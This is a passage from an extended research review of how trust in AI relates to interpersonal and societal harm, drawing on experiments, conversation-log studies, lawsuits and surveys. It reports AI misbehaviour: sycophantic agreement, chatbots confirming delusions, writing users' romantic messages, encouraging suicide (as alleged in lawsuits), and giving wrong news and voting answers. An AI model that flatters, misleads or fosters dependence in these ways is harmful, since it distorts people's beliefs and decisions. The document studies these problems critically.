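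In the summary of their results, Fang and colleagues link trust to dependence and problematic use, but not to loneliness. Sun and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were less lonely. A high trust score may therefore be a sign of attachment but not of isolation.

The researchers detected no difference between the chatbot versions, but every participant used a chatbot, so the randomised results don't show that chatbots are harmless either. To find out whether chatbots make people lonelier, a trial would need a group that didn't use them.

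*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and doing so may have made them lonelier over time, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Repeated measurements help to show which came first, but people chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot, so some other change in their lives might explain both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

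### When people trust each other less

In the experiments on sycophancy, trust in the AI rose while people became less willing to repair a relationship. AI can also affect how much people trust each other. A score of that trust measures harm to the relationship directly, because relationships depend partly on trust.

In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants to study how admitting to using AI for work affects trust. The tasks ranged from writing to art. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that trust fell by 16% for a professor, 18% for a firm and 20% for a designer. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear. Schilke and Reimann also found that people whose AI use was revealed by others lost even more of the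 participants' trust than people who admitted it.

The researchers looked for the reasons in a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026). They define trust as Mayer and colleagues do. In written interviews and then in an experiment with invented situations, they found three concerns about people who admit to using AI:

- *Typicality*: they are not doing the work in the normal way.
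- *Commitment*: they are not putting in the effort themselves.
- *Authenticity*: the result may not reflect their own judgement.

A manager might tell her team that she used ChatGPT to choose which job candidates to interview. Her colleagues may have no complaint about the shortlist but still trust her less, because they expected her to read the applications. If they trust her less partly because using AI this way is unusual, some of that trust may return as the practice becomes common, though doubts about effort and authenticity could last longer.

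Whether the loss of trust is harmful depends on whether it is warranted. If the manager never checked the shortlist, her colleagues have learned something important about her, and their lower trust may be well calibrated. But if she read every application and used ChatGPT only for a second opinion, they have penalized her for being honest about using it.

The results also give people a reason to hide their use of AI. An employer who judged managers by how much their teams trusted them would, on average, favour those who used AI secretly and were never caught. As with sycophantic chatbots, the manager who misled people most successfully could get the highest trust score.

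Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, propose that habits from talking to chatbots could carry over into human conversation, which they call *norm leakage*. Chatbots answer instantly and do what they are told, and rude users face almost no consequences, so someone used to this might become less patient with a colleague who disagrees or needs time to think. This is still mainly a hypothesis, though they cite early experiments in which AI had short-term effects on people's social judgements.

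### Which harms researchers have tied to a trust measure

The evidence differs greatly between kinds of interpersonal harm. In the table, "direct link" means researchers measured both trust and the harm, or something close to the harm, in the same study.

| Harm | Direct link to a trust measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired conflict | Yes: sycophancy raised trust in the AI and lowered willingness to make amends | Stated intentions, and no neutral comparison |
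| Emotional dependence | Yes: people with more trust in the chatbot were more dependent on it | Correlation only |
| Loss of trust between people | Yes: trust in the person is the outcome | The loss may be warranted |
| Less satisfying relationships | No: researchers varied sycophancy and did not report trust as an outcome | Small effect |
| Loss of privacy | No | These experiments did not measure it |
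| Technology-facilitated violence | No | These experiments did not measure it |

Trust probably matters for privacy, because people are unlikely to confide in a system that they expect to expose them. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which users already disclosed more to AI than to other people. Telling a chatbot a secret creates a risk, but causes harm only if someone misuses the secret or passes it on. To link trust to this harm, researchers would have to record how much people trust a chatbot, what they reveal to it and what then happens to the information.

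Even that would leave out some of the people at risk. A woman who asks a chatbot how to deal with her brother's drinking shares his secret as well as her own. Her trust score might help predict how much she reveals, but her brother may never have used the chatbot and may not know she has told it anything.

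## Conversation logs and incident records from AI in use

Companies that run chatbots keep *logs* of what people type, how often they come back and how they rate the answers. Logs cover far more people than any experiment, and those people are using AI for their own reasons, sometimes with a lot at stake. But nobody has asked them whether they trust the chatbot, so researchers have to infer trust from users' behavior.

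| What the log contains | What it may be a sign of | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A user copies answers without editing them | Over-reliance | The answers were correct |
| A user never asks for a source | High trust | A mistake would not matter, or the user checks elsewhere |
| A user comes back every day | Dependence | The chatbot is useful for their job |
| A user writes "you know better than me" | Deference | The user is being polite or playing a role |
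| A user gives a thumbs-up | Trust or satisfaction | The user liked hearing that they were right |

A log of the conversation with the man with the sore back would contain his question about ibuprofen and the chatbot's answer, but not whether he took the tablet, rang the pharmacist or believed what he read.

### Copying, checking and editing

To find out which traces go with over-reliance, researchers need conversations in which they know that the AI was wrong. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, created some by planting mistakes in a chatbot's answers. They recruited 77 people from two universities and gave them 15 minutes for each of these tasks:

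- *Quiz*: rank 15 items by their importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot defended a wrong ranking.
- *Summary*: summarise a 700-word science article. The researchers had the chatbot change 11 facts.
- *Trip*: plan a visit to Copenhagen. The chatbot had 20 false details to offer, such as wrong admission prices.

A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, deleting and pauses of more than three seconds, both in the chatbot and on the page where participants wrote their answers.

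Liu and colleagues measured over-reliance in the summary and trip tasks as the share of planted mistakes that remained in the final answer. For the quiz, they measured how much worse people's rankings were with the chatbot than without it. The summary measure is flawed because a very short summary would contain few of the mistakes even if its writer had noticed none of them.

The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar stretches. They kept the 54 of 154 groups whose over-reliance scores held up in data reserved for testing. Scores were unusually high or low in 18 of those 54, and the researchers identified five patterns.

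| Behaviour | Task | High over-reliance | Low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Trip | Five or six copies a minute, often of whole paragraphs, with no editing | One to three copies a minute, sometimes followed by editing |
| Reading the task | Summary and trip | No pattern found | Careful scrolling through the task page at the start |
| Returning to the chatbot | Quiz | Three or four switches between pages in ten seconds | One look at the answer, then a series of independent rankings |
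| Editing | Summary | Fast scrolling, then a long copy or paste | Small changes to particular words and sentences |
| Hesitating | Quiz | A long pause, then more questions to the chatbot | No pattern found |

In the quiz, hesitation was associated with over-reliance on the chatbot. Some participants who doubted it asked it questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" instead of using the search engine open on the same screen. The chatbot replied with invented reasons, as the researchers had instructed, and one participant wrote that "it convinced me". Anyone who counted follow-up questions as checking would have classed these participants as careful.

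These patterns need testing on more people before anyone could use them to detect over-reliance. Only nine participants showed the hesitation pattern. Liu and colleagues gave each stretch of behaviour the participant's score for the whole task, so nobody knows whether the participant was over-relying during that stretch. The time limit may have caused some of the hurried copying. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to predict over-reliance.

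A chatbot company might not be able to see the most useful signals. Careful participants differed from others mainly in what they did on the task page, where they read the instructions and corrected what they had pasted. If someone pastes an answer into an email, the company that runs the chatbot usually can't see whether they edit it before sending. A company that builds AI into a word processor could see the edits, but it wouldn't know which facts were wrong.

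### Lost judgement in 1.5 million conversations

When people ask for personal advice, there may be no planted mistake or correct answer to look for. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked instead for conversations that could weaken people's judgement. They studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, the man who missed his sister's wedding might come to believe wrongly that she never wanted him there. He might adopt a chatbot's view that he owes her nothing, even though he cares about family. Or he might send her a cold message that the chatbot wrote and he does not mean.

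Relying on AI or losing a skill does not by itself count as disempowerment under this definition. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they use GPS is not disempowered, and neither is a patient who defers to a good doctor.

A transcript rarely shows what a user values or does next, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, or whether a conversation could have one of these effects. They also looked for four "amplifying factors" that might make them more likely. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It rated a conversation as severe for distorted beliefs if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot.

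Anthropic published these approximate rates:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Disempowerment potential* | | | |
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| *Amplifying factors* | | | |
| Vulnerability, such as a personal crisis | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
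| Attachment to the AI | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software, the most common subject. In some of the relationship conversations, Claude wrote users' romantic messages in full over 50 or more exchanges, with instructions on how long to wait before sending them.

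Sharma and colleagues also found signs that some users had been affected. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they had taken an action that did not fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". The researchers think these rates are probably a lower limit, since few people return to a chatbot to report a regret, but mistaken ratings could also have made the rates too high.

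All four amplifying factors were associated with greater disempowerment potential. Users who treated Claude as an authority or were attached to it were also more likely to show signs of having been affected. This is the closest the study comes to linking trust with harm, but the link comes partly from how the conversations were rated. "You know better than me" counts as a sign of treating Claude as an authority, and "I only trust your ethical guidance" counts as a sign of distorted value judgement. A user who writes one might easily write the other, and the same model rated both.

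The ratings also contain clear mistakes. Among the conversations flagged for treating Claude as an authority, a common type was the reverse, in which users made Claude call *them* "Master". When Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one level. That is a generous test on a four-level scale, because it counts as agreement when one rating of a conversation is "moderate" and the other is "severe".

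### What users liked, and what changed over a year

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 rated conversations. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average.

Approval was below average when users seemed, often from their own statements of regret, to have acted against their values or judgement, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. Ratings, like trust scores, reflect only the problems people notice, so they are less useful as a warning the more a user is misled.

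Training on user ratings could therefore encourage disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a *preference model*, a model developers use to predict which responses people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and had the preference model choose among up to 32 responses to each. Its choices were about as disempowering as responses picked at random. This model did not seem to make the problem worse, but it would not have corrected it either.

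Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. That rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months. A shift towards personal subjects cannot explain the whole increase, because the rates also rose within those subjects.

The mix of people who rate conversations may have changed too. Suppose 50 in 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 400 are complaints about bad code. If a better model eliminates 300 of the complaints, the disempowering share rises from 5% to about 7% (50 out of 700), even though people use the chatbot in the same way. Sharma and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase came from changes like this.

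### Emotional reliance on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company is looking for attachment that comes at the expense of people's relationships, well-being or obligations. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

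These figures do not show whether ChatGPT's users are more attached than Claude's, because the companies used different definitions and counted different things. Anthropic counted conversations, while OpenAI counted users and messages. The unit makes a large difference. If 100 people each send 50 messages in a week, and only one of them expresses attachment, in ten messages, the rate is 1% of users but 0.2% of messages.

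OpenAI also estimated that an update had reduced unwanted responses to emotionally reliant users by about 80%. This measures how well ChatGPT followed OpenAI's guidelines, such as encouraging people to see their friends. It does not show that anyone became less attached to ChatGPT. The clinicians who judged responses on mental health and emotional reliance for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so there is no firm standard for checking automated ratings.

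### Why most flags for a rare problem can be wrong

OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations shows real emotional dependence. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, it would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
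|---|---|---|---|
| Real dependence | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No dependence | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, about 8%, are correct. A company that warned every flagged user would bother about 11 people who did not need the warning for each one who did. If it reported the share of conversations flagged, its figure would be 1.1%, which is 11 times the true rate.

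Researchers can correct the estimate if they know how often the detector makes each kind of mistake:

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (share of real cases caught − false-flag rate)

In the example, this gives (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.1%, the true rate. But if the researchers thought the false-flag rate was 0.9% instead of 1%, they would get 0.21%, more than double that. To measure a false-flag rate that precisely, people would have to read thousands of ordinary conversations.

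False flags can also hide a real change. If dependence doubled to 2 in 1,000 conversations, the detector would flag 1,178 of the 100,000 instead of 1,089, an increase of only 8%.

The system that Sharma and colleagues used must have a false-flag rate well below 1%, because it rated only 0.076% of conversations as severe for distorted beliefs. But moderate cases were about five times as common as severe ones. If the system mistakenly rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those cases would make up more than half of the severe group. Severe cases would still be rare, but the figure of 1 in 1,300 might be wrong.

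### Lawsuits as records of harm

Lawsuits can include an account of what happened after a conversation, which logs lack. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The states also say it falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable".

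Their examples include encouraging suicide and violence, feeding delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that trust is part of the cause, because OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, which it then abuses. Florida, which had already sued in June, claims that ChatGPT's constant affirmation makes people emotionally dependent (Quartz, 2026). Texas and California have also sued.

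OpenAI replies that it has built protections for young users that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It says "no system can be perfect" and that it will keep adding safeguards with the help of experts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) also reports that the company wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

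These complaints are allegations, and no one can calculate a rate of harm from them. People sue when they have suffered serious harm, blame the chatbot and can find a lawyer. Someone who loses touch with friends is unlikely to sue, and someone who still believes a delusion has no reason to. The number of suits also depends on the lawyers. The eight state suits share counsel and contain long identical passages, so they are not eight independent discoveries of the same problem.

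A complaint also can't prove that trust caused the harm. Suppose a man stops taking his heart medicine after ChatGPT tells him he doesn't need it. He may have trusted ChatGPT completely, he may have hated the side effects and kept asking until something agreed with him, or he may have been unable to afford a doctor. His messages might support one of these explanations, but researchers would also need to know what he thought of ChatGPT beforehand and what he would have done without it. The courts may not need to decide this, because the main charge concerns what OpenAI told the public.

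### Who holds the logs

The companies being studied hold most of the evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI chose what to count, used their own data and decided what to publish. In the Claude study, one Anthropic model rated conversations with other Anthropic models and may have missed some of the same problems they did. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of similar conversations instead of reading individual ones, which makes checking harder, and they found that the summaries were not always faithful to the originals.

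Anthropic published unflattering results, including a rise in potentially harmful conversations over time and users' approval of them. Sharma and colleagues also released their instructions for rating conversations, so other companies could apply the same definitions to their own chatbots. The researchers recommend following users across several conversations and interviewing them, which would help show whether someone who defers to a chatbot in one conversation does so every day.

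Governments can demand records that companies have not published. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general sent OpenAI a subpoena that covers how it keeps users engaged and handles sycophancy (eWeek, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). OpenAI said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

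Journalists have studied smaller collections. According to PPC Land, Florida's complaint cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, in which the chatbot said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That is a large sample for measuring how often a chatbot agrees with people, though the ratio doesn't show how often "yes" was the right answer. Rare harms are harder to study with a sample this size. If severe distortion of beliefs were as common in ChatGPT as in Claude, 47,000 conversations would contain only about 36 cases.

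## Population surveys and harm to public information and institutions

A company's logs cover only the people who use its chatbot. Population surveys also reach people who use a different chatbot or none at all, so they could in principle show how much a whole society trusts AI.

The survey covering the most countries is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The researchers questioned 48,340 adults in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Like Mayer and colleagues, they define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. They measured it with seven questions, such as how willing people were to rely on information from an AI system or to share information about themselves with it, and found that 46% were willing to trust AI. Another nine items measured how trustworthy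 people thought AI systems were. About 65% thought the systems were technically capable, for example at producing accurate output, but only 52% thought they were safe and ethical.

Other surveys about trust and AI concern different things:

- *Companies.* Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". A third (33%) had at least some. Gallup found in 2026 that most Americans had little or no trust in businesses' use of AI, and that this trust had fallen.
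- *A feature.* Pew asked 5,166 US adults in August 2026 about the AI summaries that appear above search results. According to the news site Plainspoke (2026), 58% of those who had seen the summaries trusted the information at least some, up from 53% a year earlier.
- *Products.* The Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, surveyed six countries in June and July 2025. On average, 29% of people said they trusted ChatGPT and 18% trusted Google's Gemini.
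- *Politicians.* Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 US adults that AP-NORC, a polling centre, carried out in September 2026. It asked which party people trusted to handle AI better. The largest group (39%) trusted neither.

### How much the wording matters

These results are hard to compare because the surveys differed in their respondents, dates and answer options. Gillespie and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because they randomly assigned each respondent to answer questions about one of four kinds of AI.

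| Kind of AI | Willing to trust it |
|---|---|
| AI used in healthcare | 52% |
| AI systems in general | 45% |
| Generative AI | 44% |
| AI used in hiring and promotion | 42% |

Healthcare AI was the most trusted kind in 42 of the 47 countries. But respondents had first read that doctors use this AI to inform their decisions, so some may have been rating their trust in the doctor. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether they would trust a chatbot's medical advice with no doctor involved.

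People seem to trust AI companies less than some of their products. In the US, 33% of people have at least some confidence in the companies, while 58% have at least some trust in search summaries, although the second figure excludes people who had not seen one. In a CNN poll that ABC News reported in June 2026, 69% of respondents trusted AI companies only "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for users.

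The reported level of confidence also depends on the cut-off. The 33% in Pew's survey combines the 25% who chose "some" with the 8% who chose "quite a bit" or "a great deal". A journalist could use the same answers to report that a third of Americans have confidence in AI companies, or that fewer than one in ten do.

### Using AI more and trusting it less

In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 66% of people said they deliberately used AI at least every few months, but only 46% were willing to trust it. People who trusted AI more also tended to use it more (a correlation of 0.48). But in the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% by late 2024, while the share of employees using it at work rose from 54% to 67%.

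Gillespie and colleagues suggest that experience has taught people about AI's limitations. Alternatively, AI may have spread to more sceptical people, who use it because their employer or classmates do. The team questioned different people each time, so the results cannot show whether any individual's trust changed.

People can use AI heavily without having a favourable opinion of it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026 and found that among heavy users, more had a negative view of AI (34%) than a positive one (23%).

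The share of people who report using AI also depends on how the question is worded. AP-NORC found that 21% of US adults "have used or plan to use AI" to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. In a Pew survey of 5,273 adults two weeks later, only 8% said they were using AI chatbots for information about the 2026 elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). AP-NORC's question included planned use, and "AI" could cover summaries that appear in ordinary searches.

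People may also use AI without knowing it. Gillespie and colleagues found that about 90% of respondents used social media, but 47% did not know that it relies on AI.

### What people picture when they hear "AI"

Pew asked its February 2026 sample what type of AI first came to mind. The most common answer was chatbots (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI or language models (6%). Only 1% thought of medicine, and almost nobody thought of driverless cars.

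If people who picture different things when asked about AI also differ in how much they trust it, a national score can change without anyone changing their opinion of a particular system. Suppose half of those who picture chatbots trust AI, compared with a fifth of everyone else. If 30 people in 100 picture chatbots, 29 of the 100 will say they trust AI (15 + 14). If advertising raises the number who picture chatbots to 60, 38 will say so (30 + 8).

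Researchers can find out what people had in mind when they answered a trust question by then asking them to explain in their own words. Landesvatter and Bauer (2024) used this method, called *open-ended probing*, in *How valid are trust survey measures?* and sorted the explanations with machine learning. A survey of trust in AI could use it to report separate scores for people who were thinking of a chatbot, a robot or a company.

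When surveys ask people whether they trust AI, some may answer based on their trust in institutions. In a statistical model by Gillespie and colleagues, the strongest predictor of trust in AI was a combination of confidence in the organisations that develop and use it and belief that current laws make it safe (0.62 on a standardised scale). Expected benefits came second (0.23), and knowledge of AI was a weaker predictor (0.11). Someone who has lost faith in their government might therefore give a chatbot a lower trust score even if it works as well as before. However, all the answers came from one survey, so the model cannot show what caused what.

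### Whether countries can be compared

In the same survey, willingness to trust AI ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria. It averaged 39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones. These figures are comparable only if people with the same level of trust give the same answers in every country, a property statisticians call *measurement invariance*.

A simple model of a person's answer to one item is:

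rating = starting point + (sensitivity × trust) + random error

The starting point is higher in a country where people tend to agree with statements or where the translation sounds milder. Sensitivity is how much the rating rises as trust rises. Researchers test for three levels of invariance:

1. *Configural*: the same items group together in each country.
2. *Metric*: each item also has the same sensitivity, so researchers can compare how strongly trust is related to something else, such as use.
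3. *Scalar*: each item also has the same starting point, so researchers can compare average scores.

Researchers test for invariance by fitting one factor model to all the countries at once, then requiring the sensitivities to be equal across countries, and then the starting points as well. If the fit becomes much worse at some step, that level of invariance does not hold.

Gillespie and colleagues reported an average trust score of 5.0 out of 7 in China and 3.8 in the United States. If Chinese participants gave ratings 0.5 points higher than Americans with the same trust, the real difference would be 0.7 points instead of 1.2. This is realistic because Sun and colleagues found such differences between the two countries for some items in their own questionnaire. Gillespie and colleagues had professionals translate the questions and others translate them back into English, and they checked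 that the items agreed with one another. Their methods appendix describes no test of invariance, and neither careful translation nor agreement between items can replace one.

The samples differ too. About 87% of participants in India and 82% in Egypt had a university degree, far higher shares than in either country's population. The difference between advanced and emerging economies remained after the team adjusted for age and education. But the survey was online, so it left out people without internet access, and the adjustment cannot show what they think.

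### Who trusts too much?

Average trust in a chatbot across a country can look well calibrated even if no individual's trust is. Suppose the chatbot answers 80% of questions correctly. If half the population believes it is right 60% of the time and the other half believes it is always right, the average estimate is 80%.

Averages also hide differences by age. In the Annenberg survey, 53% of adults under 30 had a negative view of AI, compared with 32% of those 65 and older. McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, reports that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. But Plainspoke reports that 76% of adults under 30 often see AI summaries in search results, compared with 33% of those 65 and older. A student who thinks AI is bad for society may still copy its answer into an essay, so opinion surveys cannot show which age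 group relies on AI too much.

Questions about specific behaviour are more useful. Two-thirds of the employees surveyed by Gillespie and colleagues said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. These are still self-reports, and people can only report the mistakes they know about.

### How individual trust could harm society

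Surveys of individuals are relevant to harm to social systems only if many people's trust can together damage public information or institutions. This could happen, for example, if many people rely on a few systems that make the same errors.

Suppose 1,000 voters each ask when the polls close. If each asks a different acquaintance, and each acquaintance independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 100 voters will get a wrong answer, and usually between 80 and 120. If they all ask one chatbot that gives everyone the same answer, with a 10% chance that it is wrong, there is a 90% chance that nobody is misled and a 10% chance that all 1,000 are. The average is 100 in both cases, but the chatbot carries a much higher risk of misleading every voter.

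Real chatbots fall in between, because they don't always give the same answer to the same question. But use is concentrated in a few products. In Pew's February survey, 44% of US adults used ChatGPT, 24% used Gemini and 17% used Microsoft's Copilot. Different products may also share errors if they learned from the same web pages.

People who trust an answer may not check it. In *Google users are less likely to click on links*, Lieb (2025) analyzed browsing from March 2025 and found that people clicked through to other websites less often when an AI summary appeared. They may have done so because they trusted the summary, or only because it answered a question with little at stake. Google also decides which searches produce a summary, so those searches may differ from the rest.

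AI could also do harm by reducing trust in things that deserve it. If people know that convincing fakes are common, they may start to doubt real photographs and accurate reporting. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish between people using AI to spread propaganda and AI making errors, such as inventing legal citations. Either could make people more suspicious of information in general. But a measure of trust in chatbots might miss the effect of propaganda, because people who read the propaganda may never have used a chatbot.

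Gillespie and colleagues found that 70% of people agreed that they find it hard to trust online information because they don't know whether it is real or AI-generated. This is weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because the statement combines distrust with a reason for it, and people who distrusted online information for other reasons couldn't say so. Some of the distrust may also be warranted. To measure harm, researchers need to test whether people have become less willing to believe true information.

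### AI labels and trust in news

Experiments on labels come closer to such a test. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. When a headline was labelled as AI-generated, people rated it as less accurate and were less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a human or AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label.

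A label that lowers belief in true and false headlines equally does not help people tell them apart. If readers believe 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, and labels reduce these figures to 60% and 30%, the gap is still 30 points. Altay and Gilardi traced the effect to readers' assumption that AI had written the labelled headlines without human supervision, so a more precise label might do less damage.

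Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon (2024) found in *Or They Could Just Not Use It?* that Americans considered news less trustworthy when a label said AI had produced it, even though they did not rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. The effect was concentrated among people who already trusted news more, and listing the article's sources largely removed it. News organisations that disclose their use of AI may therefore lose trust among the readers who trust them most, much as the professor and the designer in Schilke and Reimann's experiments lost trust when they disclosed theirs.

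Surveys consistently find that people react negatively to AI involvement, but differ on how strongly. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 12% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI and 62% with news made entirely by humans. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Kennedy, 2025) reports that Americans' expected reactions to learning that AI was involved were more negative than positive in all seven situations Pew described, although many people had no opinion. Respondents were predicting their reactions to imaginary situations, and people may react less strongly to a small label on a story that interests them.

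### When AI assistants get the news wrong

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common problem was poor sourcing (31% of answers), such as attributing a claim to an outlet that had not made it, and 20% of answers had major problems with accuracy. Developers have since replaced the models tested.

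In related research by the BBC, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they trusted AI to summarise news accurately. People also said they would hold news organisations partly responsible for errors in AI summaries. If they do, a chatbot that misquotes an accurate BBC report could reduce trust in the BBC. A survey that measured only trust in the chatbot would miss this damage.

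*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of people who get news from chatbots see information they consider inaccurate at least sometimes. This could reflect healthy caution, but only 29% find it easy to tell what is true, according to Plainspoke. Pew did not check the news, so some of the information people considered inaccurate may have been accurate reports that they disliked.

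### An illustration: wrong answers about voting

To estimate how many people a chatbot misleads, researchers need to know how many people ask it questions (from surveys), how often it is wrong (from tests of the system) and how often people act on its answers. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), NPR reported a test in which 14% of chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated.

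Suppose that in a group of 1,000 adults, each person who uses AI for election information asks it one question about how to vote, and that 14% of the answers are bad. The table estimates the number of people who ask from three survey results, and applies two invented rates of reliance.

| | AP-NORC: candidates or issues (21%) | AP-NORC: how to vote (12%) | Pew: election information (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
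| People who ask | 210 | 120 | 80 |
| People who get a bad answer | 29 | 17 | 11 |
| People who act on it if 90% rely on the answer | 26 | 15 | 10 |
| People who act on it if 20% rely on the answer | 6 | 3 | 2 |

These numbers don't measure harm. AP-NORC's 21% is for information about candidates and issues, so the 12% for how to vote is more relevant here, and both figures include people who only planned to use AI. Acting on a bad answer also doesn't always stop someone from voting. A person who misses the registration deadline may be unable to vote, but one who goes to the wrong polling station may still have time to reach the right one.

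The reliance rate is missing, and it affects the estimated number of people misled more than the choice of survey does. Raising the rate from 20% to 90% multiplies that number by 4.5, while replacing Pew's figure with AP-NORC's highest one multiplies it by 2.6. Asking "How much do you trust AI?" cannot measure the rate, because trust often predicts reliance poorly in experiments. Researchers could instead ask people soon after they consult a chatbot what answer they got and whether they checked it, then ask after the election what they did.

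### Social-system harms without a trust measure

Surveys cover some kinds of social-system harm much better than others.

| Harm | What the surveys measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Trust in AI summaries and doubts about online content | Whether people believe fewer true things or more false ones |
| Political and civic | Worry about manipulated elections (64% in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues) | Any trust measure linked to votes or participation |
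| Socio-economic | Worry about lost jobs | Any trust measure |
| Cultural | Comfort with AI-made work | Any trust measure linked to cultural damage |
| Environmental | Worry about AI's environmental impact | Any trust measure |

Worry is a poor guide to harm, because people can worry about elections that nobody has manipulated and overlook a campaign that succeeded.

A trust measure may not be worth developing for some of these harms. An illustrator can lose work to a cheap image generator whether or not her former clients trust it. Someone who distrusts AI but uses it all day for work adds as much to its energy use as an enthusiast who asks the same questions.
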